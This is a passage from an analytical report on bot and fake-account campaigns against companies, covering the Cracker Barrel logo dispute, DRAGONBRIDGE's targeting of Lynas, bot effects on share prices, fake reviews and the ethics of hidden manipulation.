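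A campaign that Shanghai began in June 2026 also targets maliciously talking down the car market and inciting "irrational" consumer protests, according to TMTPost, in *上海启动规范汽车行业网上信息传播秩序专项整治行动*. Officials could apply rules this broad to real customers. Gizchina's *How China's "Black Traffic" Industry Targeted Xiaomi* cites a Chinese newspaper's argument that concerns about Xiaomi's door handles and driver-assistance system are legitimate and deserve answers.

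### Bell Pottinger and the Guptas

The British public relations firm Bell Pottinger worked for the Guptas, a wealthy business family close to Jacob Zuma, then South Africa's president. Critics accused it of trying to distract from the family's dealings by stirring up anger at "white monopoly capital", a phrase that blames white-owned business for the country's inequality. Its trade body later expelled it, and the firm collapsed in 2017.

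Bell Pottinger's work for the Gupta family is well documented, and many Twitter accounts promoted the "white monopoly capital" message. But the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Astroturfing, Twitterbots, Amplification* (2017) acknowledged that leaked emails, industry inquiries and months of reporting had not confirmed a direct link between the firm and any of the accounts. The online campaign also continued after the firm collapsed. Another contractor, the family's political allies or real people who agreed with the message may have run it.

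In the Samsung case, by contrast, investigators had payment records and confessions. When a client hires a firm to run the accounts, leaked emails may not be enough to link the client to them.

### A pro-China network against a mining company

In June 2022, the cybersecurity company Mandiant reported that a pro-China network, which it calls DRAGONBRIDGE and Graphika calls Spamouflage, was attacking Lynas Rare Earths. Lynas is an Australian company that mines and processes rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It was planning a plant in Texas under a contract with the US Department of Defense. Mandiant's *Pro-PRC DRAGONBRIDGE influence campaign targets Australian Rare Earths mining company* (2022) attributes the choice of target to China's wish to protect its dominance of the rare earths market.

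Some of the accounts posed as Texans and warned that the plant would damage the environment, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining*. They also called for protests. None took place, so the accounts posted photos of older protests in Malaysia as if the campaign had succeeded, according to *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. The operators evidently followed company news, because they began targeting two other firms, Appia and USA Rare Earth, after those firms announced new mining plans.

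The whole network had thousands of inauthentic accounts, according to HSToday, which published the opening of Mandiant's report, but only a subset attacked the mining companies. Mandiant recognised the accounts by clustered creation dates, English-sounding names followed by random characters, and identical posts about sport or inspirational quotes.

It is less clear who directed them. Mandiant said it lacked the data to attribute the activity to a specific actor. Yet in the company's announcement, its vice-president of intelligence, John Hultquist, referred to attacks by "Chinese information operations". Albert Zhang of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quoted by fDi Intelligence, called the network "Chinese Communist party-backed". The posts also attacked President Biden's decision to speed up American mining of critical minerals, and few besides China would gain from stopping both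 that and the Texas plant. This is good evidence that the accounts served China's interests, but it does not show who directed them.

Zhang considered it the first time the network had attacked a company for strategic purposes. Other state-linked accounts had already used a company in a hoax in 2014, when dozens of fake accounts reported an explosion at the Columbian Chemicals plant in Louisiana that never happened. They backed up the story with fake CNN screenshots and a fake claim of responsibility by ISIS. First Draft's *Sockpuppets and spambots* quotes the journalist Adrian Chen, who investigated the hoax and traced it to the Internet Research Agency. The hoax seems to have been meant to frighten the public, not to hurt the company's sales.

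### Activists and the Nike advertisement

In September 2018, Nike launched an advertising campaign with Colin Kaepernick, an American football player who had knelt during the national anthem to protest against racism. President Trump criticised the campaign, some customers filmed themselves destroying Nike products, and many people called for a boycott.

APCO and Morpheus Cyber Security studied the first week of tweets. They identified 668 users who had each posted at least ten negative tweets or retweets, and found "inorganic traits" in 426 of them (64%). These traits included posting more than 50 tweets a day, mostly about politics, and posting hundreds of thousands of tweets from a new account.

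The 426 accounts shouldn't count as fake. Plenty of real people tweet about politics all day, and a sample of users with at least ten hostile tweets in one week will include many of them. Neither trait shows who ran an account. APCO also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it advises companies on their reputations.

The evidence of coordination is stronger. One group's website suggested that supporters post ten tweets at a time and wait a few minutes between batches, probably to avoid suspension. In one coordinated campaign, 300 users posted about 2,133 tweets and retweets, or roughly seven each. Only 58 of them were among the 668. The campaign's users may well have been real supporters. Nobody has identified a single organiser behind the wider boycott.

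By 19 September, fewer than 10% of the 668 accounts were still tweeting about the subject. APCO calls the campaign a largely unsuccessful influence operation, but genuine anger about an advertisement also fades within two weeks.

### Bots that join somebody else's boycott

Some bot operators damage companies they have no interest in. Cyabra calls it a "collateral attack" when bots built for another purpose add a trending negative hashtag to their posts so that more people see them. Fake profiles used #BoycottBolt, aimed at a ride-hailing company, to promote posts about Ghanaian politics, musicians and football. Others added #BoycottTyson to messages wishing people good night, apparently to make their accounts look active.

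Cyabra illustrates this with screenshots but doesn't count the accounts or name an operator. The basic claim is still believable, because someone angry at Bolt would have no reason to post about Ghanaian musicians under that hashtag. A company that counted every post with the hashtag as a complaint would overestimate the boycott.

### What a study of 29 million tweets can show

Single cases don't show how common bots are in discussions of brands. *A big data approach to examining social bots on Twitter* (Liu, 2019) examined that question using 29 million tweets about 24 brands in seven industries. Liu used software to classify the tweets as positive or negative and then ran a fixed-effects model. She reported that bots significantly distorted information about all 24 brands and were significantly more effective at spreading word of mouth, mainly through volume and emotion.

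A fixed-effects model uses panel data, which follow the same units, such as brands, over several periods. A simple version is:

y_it = α_i + βx_it + u_it

Here y_it could be the number of times people share posts about brand i in week t, and x_it the number of bot tweets about that brand in the same week. Each brand has its own constant, α_i, which absorbs whatever makes one brand permanently more talked about than another, so β depends only on changes within each brand. The term u_it covers everything else.

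Suppose a bank gets 100 bot tweets and 1,000 shares in one week, then 200 and 1,100 in the next. An airline gets 1,000 bot tweets and 5,000 shares, then 1,100 and 5,100. Comparing the two brands in the first week suggests that each extra bot tweet brings 4.4 shares, but people may talk more about the airline for other reasons. Within each brand, 100 more bot tweets went with 100 more shares, so β is 1.

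Even that figure doesn't prove that bots caused the shares. If the airline cancels hundreds of flights in the second week, passengers and bots will both post more, and β will include the effect of the passengers' anger. Adding a constant for each week controls for events that affect all brands equally, such as Christmas, but not for the cancelled flights. Bots may also join discussions that are already growing, as they did with #BoycottBolt.

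The result also depends on identifying the bots correctly. Some bots that tweet about brands post discounts or advertise for the brand itself, so bots can distort discussion of a brand without attacking it. Liu's findings are good evidence that bot activity and word of mouth about brands are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

### What business took from politics

Attacks on companies borrow from political debate, most clearly by using culture-war issues. The argument over Nike was about race and patriotism. In January 2024, accounts that Cyabra classed as fake accused the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths of hating Australia and promoting "woke" ideas.

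*Characterizing Fake News Targeting Corporations* (Zhou, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) examines Reddit comments from 2016 to 2019 that mentioned large American companies in the S&P 500 index and linked to unreliable news sites. Politics and societal issues were among the main subjects of the linked articles, along with products, corporate affairs and brands. Articles about slow-growing companies tended to be political. The study didn't look for bots, and it counted every article from those sites as fake.

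State involvement is a second feature that attacks on companies borrowed from political campaigns, since DRAGONBRIDGE was a political network before it attacked Lynas. The evidence that they also borrowed invented personas is weaker. The accounts that attacked Smart in 2014 already had followers and regular posting habits, although DRAGONBRIDGE's personas, who were presented as Texans worried about a local cause, were more like the Americans invented by the Internet Research Agency.

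In the Philippines, the commercial case came before the best-known political one. According to the Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders*, Rappler later spent three months tracing 26 fake Facebook accounts as part of its work on a network that supported Rodrigo Duterte, who won the presidency in 2016. There is no evidence that the same people ran both operations, but if Duterte's network came later, it can't have been the model for the commercial one.

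### How commercial and political campaigns differ

| | Political campaigns | Campaigns against companies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Win votes, discredit opponents or change support for a policy | Take customers, stop a project, force a change of policy or earn money from attention |
| Duration | Often months, with a vote as the deadline | Days for Smart, about two weeks for Nike, five years for Samsung's writers |
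| Target's reply | Public denial, or action by governments and platforms | Smart went quiet, Nike kept its advertisement, BYD used police, courts and rewards |
| Visible outcome | Rarely a measurable change in votes; one annulled election in Romania | Smart's Twitter campaign stopped; no protests against Lynas |

Short bursts seem typical of attacks on companies, but the evidence is thin. Zhou and colleagues treated a month as a coordinated event if a company's share of fake news was more than two standard deviations above its average. But a burst can also follow ordinary news. The peaks in early 2017 and late 2018 mainly concerned Google and Facebook, which were then facing accusations of political bias and of failing to remove harmful content. Samsung's writers, by contrast, had reason to continue because the company always had new phones to sell.

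Companies may also be slower than politicians to notice attacks, because politicians have supporters and journalists watching for fake videos posted by their opponents. Lynas and Appia learned of the attacks on them from Mandiant, and Appia's chief executive said that the company had tried to investigate but "couldn't figure out anything".

Zhou and colleagues think consumers, employees and investors may be easier to sway than voters, because political beliefs are deeply held, but they didn't test this. Their idea is plausible for a choice between two phone plans, where people have little at stake, but less so for a boycott over race or patriotism, which mostly attracts people who already hold strong views.

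The more important difference may be who has to be persuaded. Changing an election requires persuading thousands of voters, while a few executives can withdraw an advertisement or policy in an afternoon. An attack on a company could therefore succeed without changing any customer's mind, if those executives mistake the bots' posts for public opinion.

Bots may have amplified the American activist Robby Starbuck's campaigns against corporate diversity policies. Tractor Supply, John Deere and Harley-Davidson all changed their policies after he criticised them. According to Axios' *Bots fuel "viral" posts on social media, distorting public sentiment*, public relations specialists at Jackson Spalding attributed much of the engagement with such posts to bots. The companies' reversals got 77% more media mentions and about 40% more social media interactions than Starbuck's original campaigns, from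 which the specialists concluded that few people had been paying attention before the reversals.

The comparison doesn't establish that. A famous company giving in to an activist is bigger news than an activist making a demand, so the reversals would probably have drawn more attention even if every earlier post had come from a real person. The companies may also have had other reasons to act. Mike Clement, who runs the consultancy Strait Insights, thought legal teams were using the campaigns as cover to end programmes they expected to bring lawsuits after a Supreme Court ruling on affirmative action. If he is right, the companies might have dropped the programmes without the bots.

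## What bot attacks do to companies: the Cracker Barrel case, share prices and reviews

In August 2025, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel withdrew a new logo a week after announcing it. Three sets of analysts later estimated how much of the online anger came from bots, and the company had to publish its sales because it is publicly listed. Few other attacks on companies have figures for both the bots and the damage, though the Cracker Barrel figures don't show that the bots caused the damage.

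### Nine days in August

The old logo, in use since 1977, showed an older man in overalls leaning on a barrel. The new one had only the chain's name and was part of a plan costing up to $700 million to modernise the restaurants and win back customers. In 2024 the chief executive, Julie Felss Masino, had told investors that customer traffic was down 16% from 2019, according to Durbin (2025), in *Cracker Barrel’s inconvenient fact*.

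On **Tuesday 19 August**, Cracker Barrel (2025) mentioned its new logo in the fourth paragraph of a press release about its autumn menu. (The Associated Press dates the announcement to 18 August, but the release and the company's later earnings call both give the 19th.) An online uproar began within hours. According to PeakMetrics, which sells monitoring of online conversations, the first accounts with many followers to call the logo "woke" included two run by people, @amuse and @PlanetOfMemes. Bots then repeated the message, and their activity peaked within 24 hours.

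On Thursday 21 August, the company held a launch event in New York, and its shares lost nearly $100 million in value, according to *Cracker Barrel's first rebrand in nearly 50 years backfired* (Lake, 2025). The rival chain Steak n' Shake reposted a critical message from an X user and added a call to fire the chief executive. Steak n' Shake belongs to the holding company of Sardar Biglari, a shareholder in Cracker Barrel who had long fought its management. In September he urged other shareholders to vote against Masino, according to *Longtime Cracker Barrel foe urges shareholders to vote against 'worse than mediocre'* (Lazarus, 2025). He had a financial interest in the dispute but didn't hide who he was.

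By Monday 25 August, Donald Trump Jr. had also criticised the logo, and some users were threatening a boycott. That day the company apologised for how it had explained the change but kept the logo (Durbin, 2025, *Cracker Barrel, under fire from Donald Trump Jr. and Steak n’ Shake*). Its shares closed at $54.26, more than 10% lower than before the announcement.

On the morning of Tuesday 26 August, President Trump wrote that Cracker Barrel should go back to its old logo. By evening the company had done so, and it thanked its guests for "sharing your voices" (Durbin, 2025).

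On Wednesday 27 August, Cracker Barrel's shares rose 8% to $62.33, above their closing price on 15 August, the Friday before the announcement.

Bot activity therefore peaked about six days before the company gave in. In between, the media covered the story, the shares fell and politicians got involved. The bots may have helped the story reach journalists, investors and politicians by pushing it into the news, but the company did not give in until the day the president intervened.

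### Three counts of the bots

| Who counted | What they counted | Share classed as bots or fake | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | A sample of 52,000 X posts from the first 24 hours | 44.5% | Sells monitoring |
| PeakMetrics | About 1,000 of those posts that called for a boycott | 49% | Sells monitoring |
| PeakMetrics | About 2.02 million X posts from 19 August to 5 September | 24% | Sells monitoring |
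| Cyabra | Profiles that discussed the logo | 21% | Sells fake-account detection |
| Consultants hired by Cracker Barrel | Activity critical of the company | 32–37% | Paid by a company that would look better if its critics were fake |

PeakMetrics counted posts and Cyabra counted accounts, so their figures can differ without either being wrong. If 21% of the accounts were bots and each posted three times as often as a person, the bots would write about 44% of the posts. This calculation doesn't confirm either figure, because the firms used different samples and detectors.

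Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* shows that the PeakMetrics sample also included every mention of Cracker Barrel, which would cover jokes, news feeds and automatic posts about the share price as well as attacks. The consultants' figure covers only critical activity, so it is closer to what the company needed to know.

About a thousand posts in the first day's sample, or 2%, were about the boycott, and 49% of those is 490 posts. PeakMetrics found that some accounts had posted the same boycott message 10 to 20 times each. At that rate, 25 to 50 accounts could have written all 490.

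PeakMetrics also reports that 70% of the boycott posts used identical wording. If 70% were identical and the detector flagged only 49%, then at least 200 posts had copied text but did not look automated. Either the detector missed them or real people were pasting a slogan, as the Nike boycotters did in 2018. (The Wall Street Journal, which published the analysis first, gives the 70% as a share of accounts. In that case the overlap can't be worked out.)

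Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel’s $100M Logo Crisis* reports that the fake profiles received 4,452,000 potential views and 3,268 engagements from genuine profiles. That is about one engagement per 1,360 potential views, which is weak support for Cyabra's claim that bots manufactured the crisis.

PeakMetrics is more careful, saying that bots did not start the dissatisfaction but "manufactured its scale". It found no sign that a foreign state was involved, and describes the initiators as ideological activists with a history of such disputes. Neither firm names anyone who ran the bots.

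### How many of the flagged posts came from bots

The share of bots, corrected for people flagged by mistake, is p = (q − f) / (s − f), where q is the share of accounts flagged, s the share of bots the detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags. Neither PeakMetrics nor Cyabra gives error rates in its article on the case, so the table shows results for three values of f, assuming that each detector catches 90% of bots.

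| Flagged share | True share if f is 10% | If f is 20% | If f is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.5% (first-day posts) | 43% | 35% | 24% |
| 49% (boycott posts) | 49% | 41% | 32% |
| 24% (all posts to 5 September) | 18% | 6% | Impossible |
| 32–37% (critical activity) | 28–34% | 17–24% | 3–12% |
| 21% (profiles) | 14% | 1% | Impossible |

The impossible entries help limit how high PeakMetrics' error rate could have been. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of human posts should flag at least 30% of any conversation, even one without bots, but PeakMetrics flagged only 24% of the two million posts. It therefore can't have wrongly flagged more than 24% of human posts on average over those 18 days. If its error rate was the same on the first day, bots wrote at least 31% of the posts in that sample.

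The error rate may well have been higher on the first day, though. The first people to post about a logo are often those who post about politics all day, and detectors tend to mistake them for bots. If the error rate were 30% on that day alone, the true share would be 24%.

A bot share of 20% to 30% is reportedly usual in heated online discussions. By that standard, the 24% for the whole conversation was ordinary, and only the first day stands out clearly. The consultants' range starts just above the usual level. But this benchmark means little unless it comes from the same detector, because the usual share will also include people mistaken for bots.

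The change in the flagged share over time is better evidence than any single percentage. The share must have fallen well below 44.5% after the first day to average 24% overall. Unless the detector's errors changed a lot, bots made up more of the conversation at the start. This fits PeakMetrics' account that bots picked up a message early and large numbers of people joined later.

These distinctions disappeared as the figures spread. In *The Scoop*, a column for public relations staff, Carter (2025) first wrote that about half of the outcry "was fake" and then that 44.5% of posts "were bots or could be bots". Gizmodo's headline credits bots with driving the outrage, but the article reports that about three quarters of the posts over the whole period came from people.

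### Did the bots cost the company money?

As evidence of financial harm, Cyabra cites a 10.5% fall in Cracker Barrel's share price between 20 and 22 August, when the fake profiles were most active. It puts the loss in market value at about $100 million and calls the fall "concrete evidence" of the damage digital manipulation can do.

Lake's figure of nearly $100 million, which is for Thursday alone, doesn't quite match a 10.5% fall in the share price. Cracker Barrel has roughly 22 million shares, so a fall of that size from about $60 would cut its market value by around $140 million.

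The timing is a bigger problem, because genuine complaints, news coverage and bot posts all rose in the same few days. The shares would have fallen at the bots' peak even if investors had ignored the bots. The loss was also brief, since someone who bought shares at the close on 15 August and sold at the close on 27 August made a small profit.

The shares had begun to recover before the company announced its change of mind. They rose 8% to $62.33 on Wednesday, so they must have closed at about $57.70 on Tuesday, 6% higher than on Monday. The president's post came out on Tuesday morning, and the company's announcement only that evening. Perhaps investors guessed from the post that the company would give in.

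Customer numbers are stronger evidence that the dispute did harm. In Cracker Barrel's *CBRL Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the finance chief said that traffic was down about 1% in the first half of August and about 8% after the 19th. In the previous three months, restaurant sales grew 5.4%, but higher prices added 5.4 points and changes in what people ordered added another point, which implies that traffic was already falling by about 1%.

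The dispute very probably drove customers away. The 16% decline since 2019 shows that the company was losing customers long before the new logo, and it explains why managers wanted a change. But it doesn't explain why traffic fell seven points further within weeks, even though the company gave every diner a free side dish with a purchase on the weekend of 23 and 24 August.

But many customers had their own reasons to dislike the logo and the lighter, less cluttered restaurants. One diner in Vicksburg, Mississippi, told the Associated Press that he wanted the place to stay as it was. Masino could have blamed the bots, yet she told investors that the research had failed to capture how much guests saw themselves in the restaurants.

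Sales kept falling after the old logo returned:

| Period | Change in sales at existing restaurants, on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | +5.4% |
| August to October 2025 | −4.7% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | −7% |
| February to April 2026 | −2.6% |

The figure for the autumn comes from Fortune (2025), which also reported an 8.5% fall in gift shop sales. The company cut its forecast of adjusted pre-tax earnings for the year from $150–190 million to $70–110 million. The worst quarter started more than two months after the dispute, when the logo was no longer news. If the bots caused that quarter's poor results, they must have left a lasting impression on the chain's customers, and nobody has tested whether they did.

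The company also planned to raise prices by 4% to 5%, faced tariffs on goods in its shops, and had to adjust how it made its biscuits after reorganising its kitchens. Its retreat may have put off other customers, since it also deleted web pages about diversity and LGBTQ people, according to Gizmodo.

Durbin (2025), in *Cracker Barrel sees lower sales, weaker customer traffic ahead in coming year*, reported that in September the company forecast a 4% to 7% fall in traffic over the whole year and had stopped remodelling its restaurants. By then it had restored the old logo and had begun returning the four restaurants with the modern design to their earlier look, which it said would take time. It evidently didn't expect the logo alone to bring customers back quickly.

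The harm was temporary. By July 2026 the shares had doubled since the start of the year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Cracker Barrel saved itself* (2026), which credits cheaper meals and a return to familiar food. Masino announced later that month that she was leaving. *Cracker Barrel CEO steps down a year after logo debacle* (Durbin, 2026) reports that shareholders had voted to keep her the previous November, and that her departure surprised a Citi analyst because sales had been improving. On 2 December Cracker Barrel (2026) raised its forecast for the current financial year.

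### What would separate the bots from the customers

Better detection alone wouldn't be enough to determine how much harm the bots did, since even a perfect count of their posts wouldn't show how many people stayed away because of them.

Researchers could compare areas where many people use X with similar areas where few do. If customer traffic at Cracker Barrel fell by 9% in the first group and 5% in the second, the four-point difference would be a rough estimate of the effect of X. That estimate would include the effect of real critics as well as bots, and people in areas with many X users might differ in other ways, such as politics or age. Comparing Cracker Barrel with similar chains in the same towns and weeks would remove the effects of weather and of general changes in how often people eat out.

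To isolate the bots' effect, researchers would need records that only X has. X could identify which accounts shared an operator, then work out which real users saw the bots' posts, or saw a human critic's post only because bots had pushed it up the ranking. X declined to comment when the Journal reported on the case.

Cracker Barrel could do some of the work itself. Its loyalty programme has more than nine million members, who account for over 35% of the sales it can trace to customers. It could ask members who stopped coming after 19 August where they first heard about the new logo and what they disliked, then compare those who read about it on X with those who noticed it on the restaurant's sign. Such memories are unreliable after a year, but a survey in September 2025 would have been cheap.

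A few executives decided on the reversal, so internal messages showing what information they relied on would be better evidence of the bots' influence than any analysis of posts. If the executives acted on the number of hostile posts, the bots mattered even if no customer ever saw what they posted. If they acted on calls from customers or on the president's statement, the bots mattered only to the extent that they had helped to cause those.

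### Bots and share prices

Bots can also move a company's share price without influencing its customers. The usual example is Cynk, a technology company whose market value rose 200-fold in 2014, to $5 billion. According to Ferrara and colleagues, a coordinated bot campaign made it look as though people were discussing the company at length, and automatic trading programs responded by buying the shares. By the time analysts noticed and trading stopped, investors had lost money.

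A 200-fold rise to $5 billion means the company had been worth about $25 million. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by all the shares, including those nobody is selling. When few shares change hands, a few buyers can add billions on paper. The same campaign would have had far less effect on a large company with millions of shares traded every day.

A single trusted account can move share prices more than many bots can. In April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that an attack on the White House had injured President Obama. The stock market fell immediately, then recovered within minutes once the report proved false. Ferrara and colleagues describe both cases as a warning about trading programs that react to social media but can't check facts.

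*Cashtag Piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2019) studied nine million tweets about companies on the main American markets. It found groups of accounts that promoted obscure, low-value shares by mentioning them together with famous ones, so that people who searched for the famous company would see the obscure one. A detector classed 71% of the accounts that posted the suspicious tweets as bots, and Twitter suspended 37% of them within months. The suspension figure doesn't depend on the detector.

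*Social Media Bots and Stock Markets* (Fan, Talavera and Tran, 2020) examines tweets about 55 large British companies in the FTSE 100. Tweets from bots were related to share returns, price swings and trading volume, both from day to day and within the day. The paper also includes an event study, which checks how prices move after an unusual burst of tweets.

An event study compares the actual return on a share with the return one would expect from the market as a whole. In the simplest version, the abnormal return is:

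AR = R − (α + βM)

R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. If α is 0, β is 1, and Cracker Barrel's shares fell 7% on a day when the market fell 1%, the abnormal return would be −6%. Cyabra's 10.5% figure is not adjusted in this way. Even an adjusted figure would show only that something specific to Cracker Barrel happened that day. It could not distinguish the effect of bots from that of disappointed investors who also thought the logo was a mistake.

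The same doubt applies to the British study. Many bots repost company news or announce price movements automatically, so we should expect a link between their tweets and trading even if no investor reads them. The evidence that bots can push up an obscure share is therefore better than the evidence that they can push down an established one. An operator trying to push a share down could bet on the fall by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Neither PeakMetrics nor Cyabra reports any such trades around the logo dispute.

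### Fake bad reviews

For a small business, a fake review can be more dangerous than a hostile hashtag, because customers read it just before they decide where to spend their money. It also lowers the average rating, especially when a business has few reviews. Ten fake one-star reviews would cut a 4.5-star average to 3.8 for a restaurant with 40 reviews, but only to 4.47 for one with 1,000.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied when businesses receive fake reviews. They used Boston restaurant reviews from the site Yelp and treated the 16% or so that Yelp's software had filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants were more likely to have fake praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. They were more likely to receive fake criticism when they faced more competition, especially from nearby independent restaurants serving similar food.

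This suggests that competitors write some of the fake criticism, but the filter doesn't identify authors. It will also have caught some honest reviews, and if honest reviewers are harsher in neighbourhoods with more choice, their reviews could explain part of the pattern.

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) studies fake reviews without relying on the filter. It compares reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only people who had booked a room could, so a fake review was much cheaper to post on TripAdvisor. Hotels with an independent competitor next door had more negative reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, relative to other hotels. Differences in quality are an unlikely explanation, since the guests and rooms are much the same on both sites.

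Neither study says that bots wrote the reviews. A rival hotelier needs only a few accounts and can type the complaints by hand.

#### What fake reviews do to sales

The main experiments test the effect of fake positive reviews. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) showed 10,000 people in the United Kingdom a shopping site that looked like Amazon. Each participant chose one of five products at the same price, one worse than the rest and one better. Participants who saw fake positive reviews of the worst product were more likely to choose it. The researchers estimated that shoppers lost about 12 cents per dollar spent. A short lesson on spotting fake reviews reduced the harm by 44%.

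*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found a similar effect on the real Amazon. The researchers joined the Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers and tracked the products promoted there. They studied a period when Amazon temporarily deleted far more reviews than usual and concluded that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales.

Fake criticism may work differently from fake praise. In Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment on a news site, readers tended to correct a false negative vote but not a false positive one. Most shoppers can't correct a false review this way, because they haven't tried the product.

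Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, which used data on Seattle restaurants, is a better guide to the damage from a lower rating. Yelp rounds averages to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.76 shows four stars and one averaging 3.74 shows three and a half, although they are almost equally good. By comparing restaurants on either side of such cut-offs, Luca estimated that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants, and chains saw none. Ten fake reviews on Yelp would therefore do little harm to Cracker Barrel, whose customers already know what to expect.

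At that rate, losing 0.7 stars would cost the small restaurant above 3.5% to 6.3% of its revenue, or $35,000 to $63,000 if it takes in $1 million a year. This assumes that the lower rating lasts all year and that Seattle's diners are typical.

#### Extortion

Criminals can extort businesses by threatening them with a loss of that size. In November 2025, Google described a scam in which people flood a business's Google Maps profile with fake one-star reviews, then contact the owner, often through a messaging app, and demand money to stop. Google introduced a form for reporting such demands and advised owners not to pay.

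Owners are tempted to pay because the demand can be much smaller than the loss. If a criminal asks the restaurant for $500 and the reviews would cost it even $3,000 a month, paying looks like a bargain. But paying shows that the method works, and nothing prevents the same person from coming back under another name.

Whether paying the criminal saves the owner money depends largely on how quickly the platform removes the reviews. If Google removes them within two days, the restaurant loses about $200 at that rate, less than the criminal demands. If removal takes a month, paying is cheaper in the short run. Faster removal also makes the scam less profitable, since fewer owners have a reason to pay.

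A message demanding money can help a restaurant owner, because it is evidence that the reviews are fake and a record of the account that sent it. Cracker Barrel's managers had no such message and had to guess which complaints were real.

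## What is wrong with distorting public perception

Using bots can be wrong even though nobody knows how many votes they have changed or how many customers they have kept away from Cracker Barrel. An operator can deceive people about who is speaking and how many agree, and can influence them without their noticing. One operator can also take up far more than a fair share of a debate and make people's opinions less independent of each other. A defence that works against one of these objections may not work against the others.

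### False speakers and false crowds

Readers use a speaker's identity as evidence. A woman's post saying that a vaccine made her ill is worthless as testimony if she doesn't exist. Identity also reveals interests, and readers trust a bad review less if they know that a rival wrote it. Identity matters least when readers can check a claim themselves, as with an arithmetic error in a company's accounts. Hiding the speaker's identity therefore does the most harm in personal stories and recommendations.

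An operator can deceive people about how many others care about something without writing a false sentence. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, and one operator posts the article from 200 accounts. Every post is true, but readers will think that 200 people cared enough to share it. A purchased like contains no statement, but people count it as somebody's approval.

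Even sensible people who judge the facts for themselves sometimes need to know how many others share a view. A minister deciding which complaints to deal with first, for example, has good reason to ask how many voters share each one. Lamo and Calo (2019) warn in their law review article *Regulating Bot Speech* that a false consensus can make fringe views look legitimate and newsworthy.

### Influence that people can't see

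*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's judgement, through arguments or incentives. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but coerced people know why they act, as when someone hands money to a robber. Manipulated people don't fully understand why they acted, so the decision is no longer entirely their own.

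On Susser and colleagues' account, true information can manipulate. They imagine smokers learning that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print graphic health warnings on cigarette packs so that smokers would drink instead. The warnings would still be true, but the public would rightly feel manipulated. Bots that post facts about a company can mislead in the same way, because readers assume that ordinary people chose to share them.

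Susser and colleagues name three marks of manipulative practices: they are hidden, they exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and they target particular people. Only the hiddenness is essential, but targeting makes the practice worse. A botnet that posts one slogan to everybody is hidden but barely targeted, while an AI account that studies a user's history before choosing an argument is both hidden and targeted.

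Some philosophers think manipulation can also be open, as in a blatant guilt trip, but this matters little for influence bots, which hide their nature by definition. It is less clear whether bots always bypass people's judgement. Someone who sees 200 recommendations and concludes that a product is popular is reasoning well from false evidence. Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation, but it is useful to distinguish false evidence from influence that bypasses judgement, because the remedies differ. Telling readers the true number would correct the false evidence, but it might not undo a liking that grew through repetition they never noticed.

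### One operator with many voices

In a debate among equals, nobody is entitled to speak a thousand times as often as everyone else. Lamo and Calo describe how bots can send a government agency so many duplicate comments that officials can't review them all, which makes public consultation nearly meaningless. Bots can also disrupt a useful hashtag. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Russian-controlled bots used #guncontrolnow to argue that stricter laws would not have prevented the deaths.

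Labelling bots would let officials filter out duplicate messages, but a thousand labelled bots could still crowd people out of a live discussion, so this wrong doesn't depend entirely on deception. Celebrities and newspaper owners also have a louder voice than most people, but their audiences can see that they are hearing one person.

Bots can also damage the judgement of a whole group. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of combined judgements to beat those of experts, depends on people judging independently. Suppose eleven people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If five of them copy a sixth, those six always form a majority, so the group is right only 60% of the time, the same as one person. If the six instead follow a crowd of bots, the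 bots' operator decides the group's answer.

People copy each other even without bots, so bot operators worsen an existing weakness. But someone who copies a friend at least benefits from the friend's judgement. The harm also reaches people who never saw the bots if they rely on the group's decision.

### When the cause is good

Susser and colleagues accept that hidden influence may be justified in extreme cases, such as stopping a kidnapping, but they insist that it still does harm, which the benefits have to outweigh. The teams that ran pro-vaccination bots in the 2014 Twitter competition could argue that protecting children from disease outweighs the harm done by a few false profiles.

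They also describe someone who agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Her friends secretly arrange for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulation, even though she made the better choice. Many people would forgive the friends, because they helped her do what she already thought was right. A bot operator can't claim to be doing the same for thousands of strangers, some of whom have decided against vaccination.

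Some of the bots that promoted vaccination also posed as anti-vaccine activists and argued against it. Doctors could have made the case for vaccination under their own names.

The US military used similar methods to discourage people from taking a Chinese vaccine. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters investigation published in the Philippines by Interaksyon, reports that fake accounts run by the military and its contractors disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched the descriptions former officials gave of the Philippine operation. Their slogan was #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". In Central Asia and the Middle East, other accounts told Muslims that Sinovac's vaccine contained pork gelatin, though the company has said that it contains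 no pig products.

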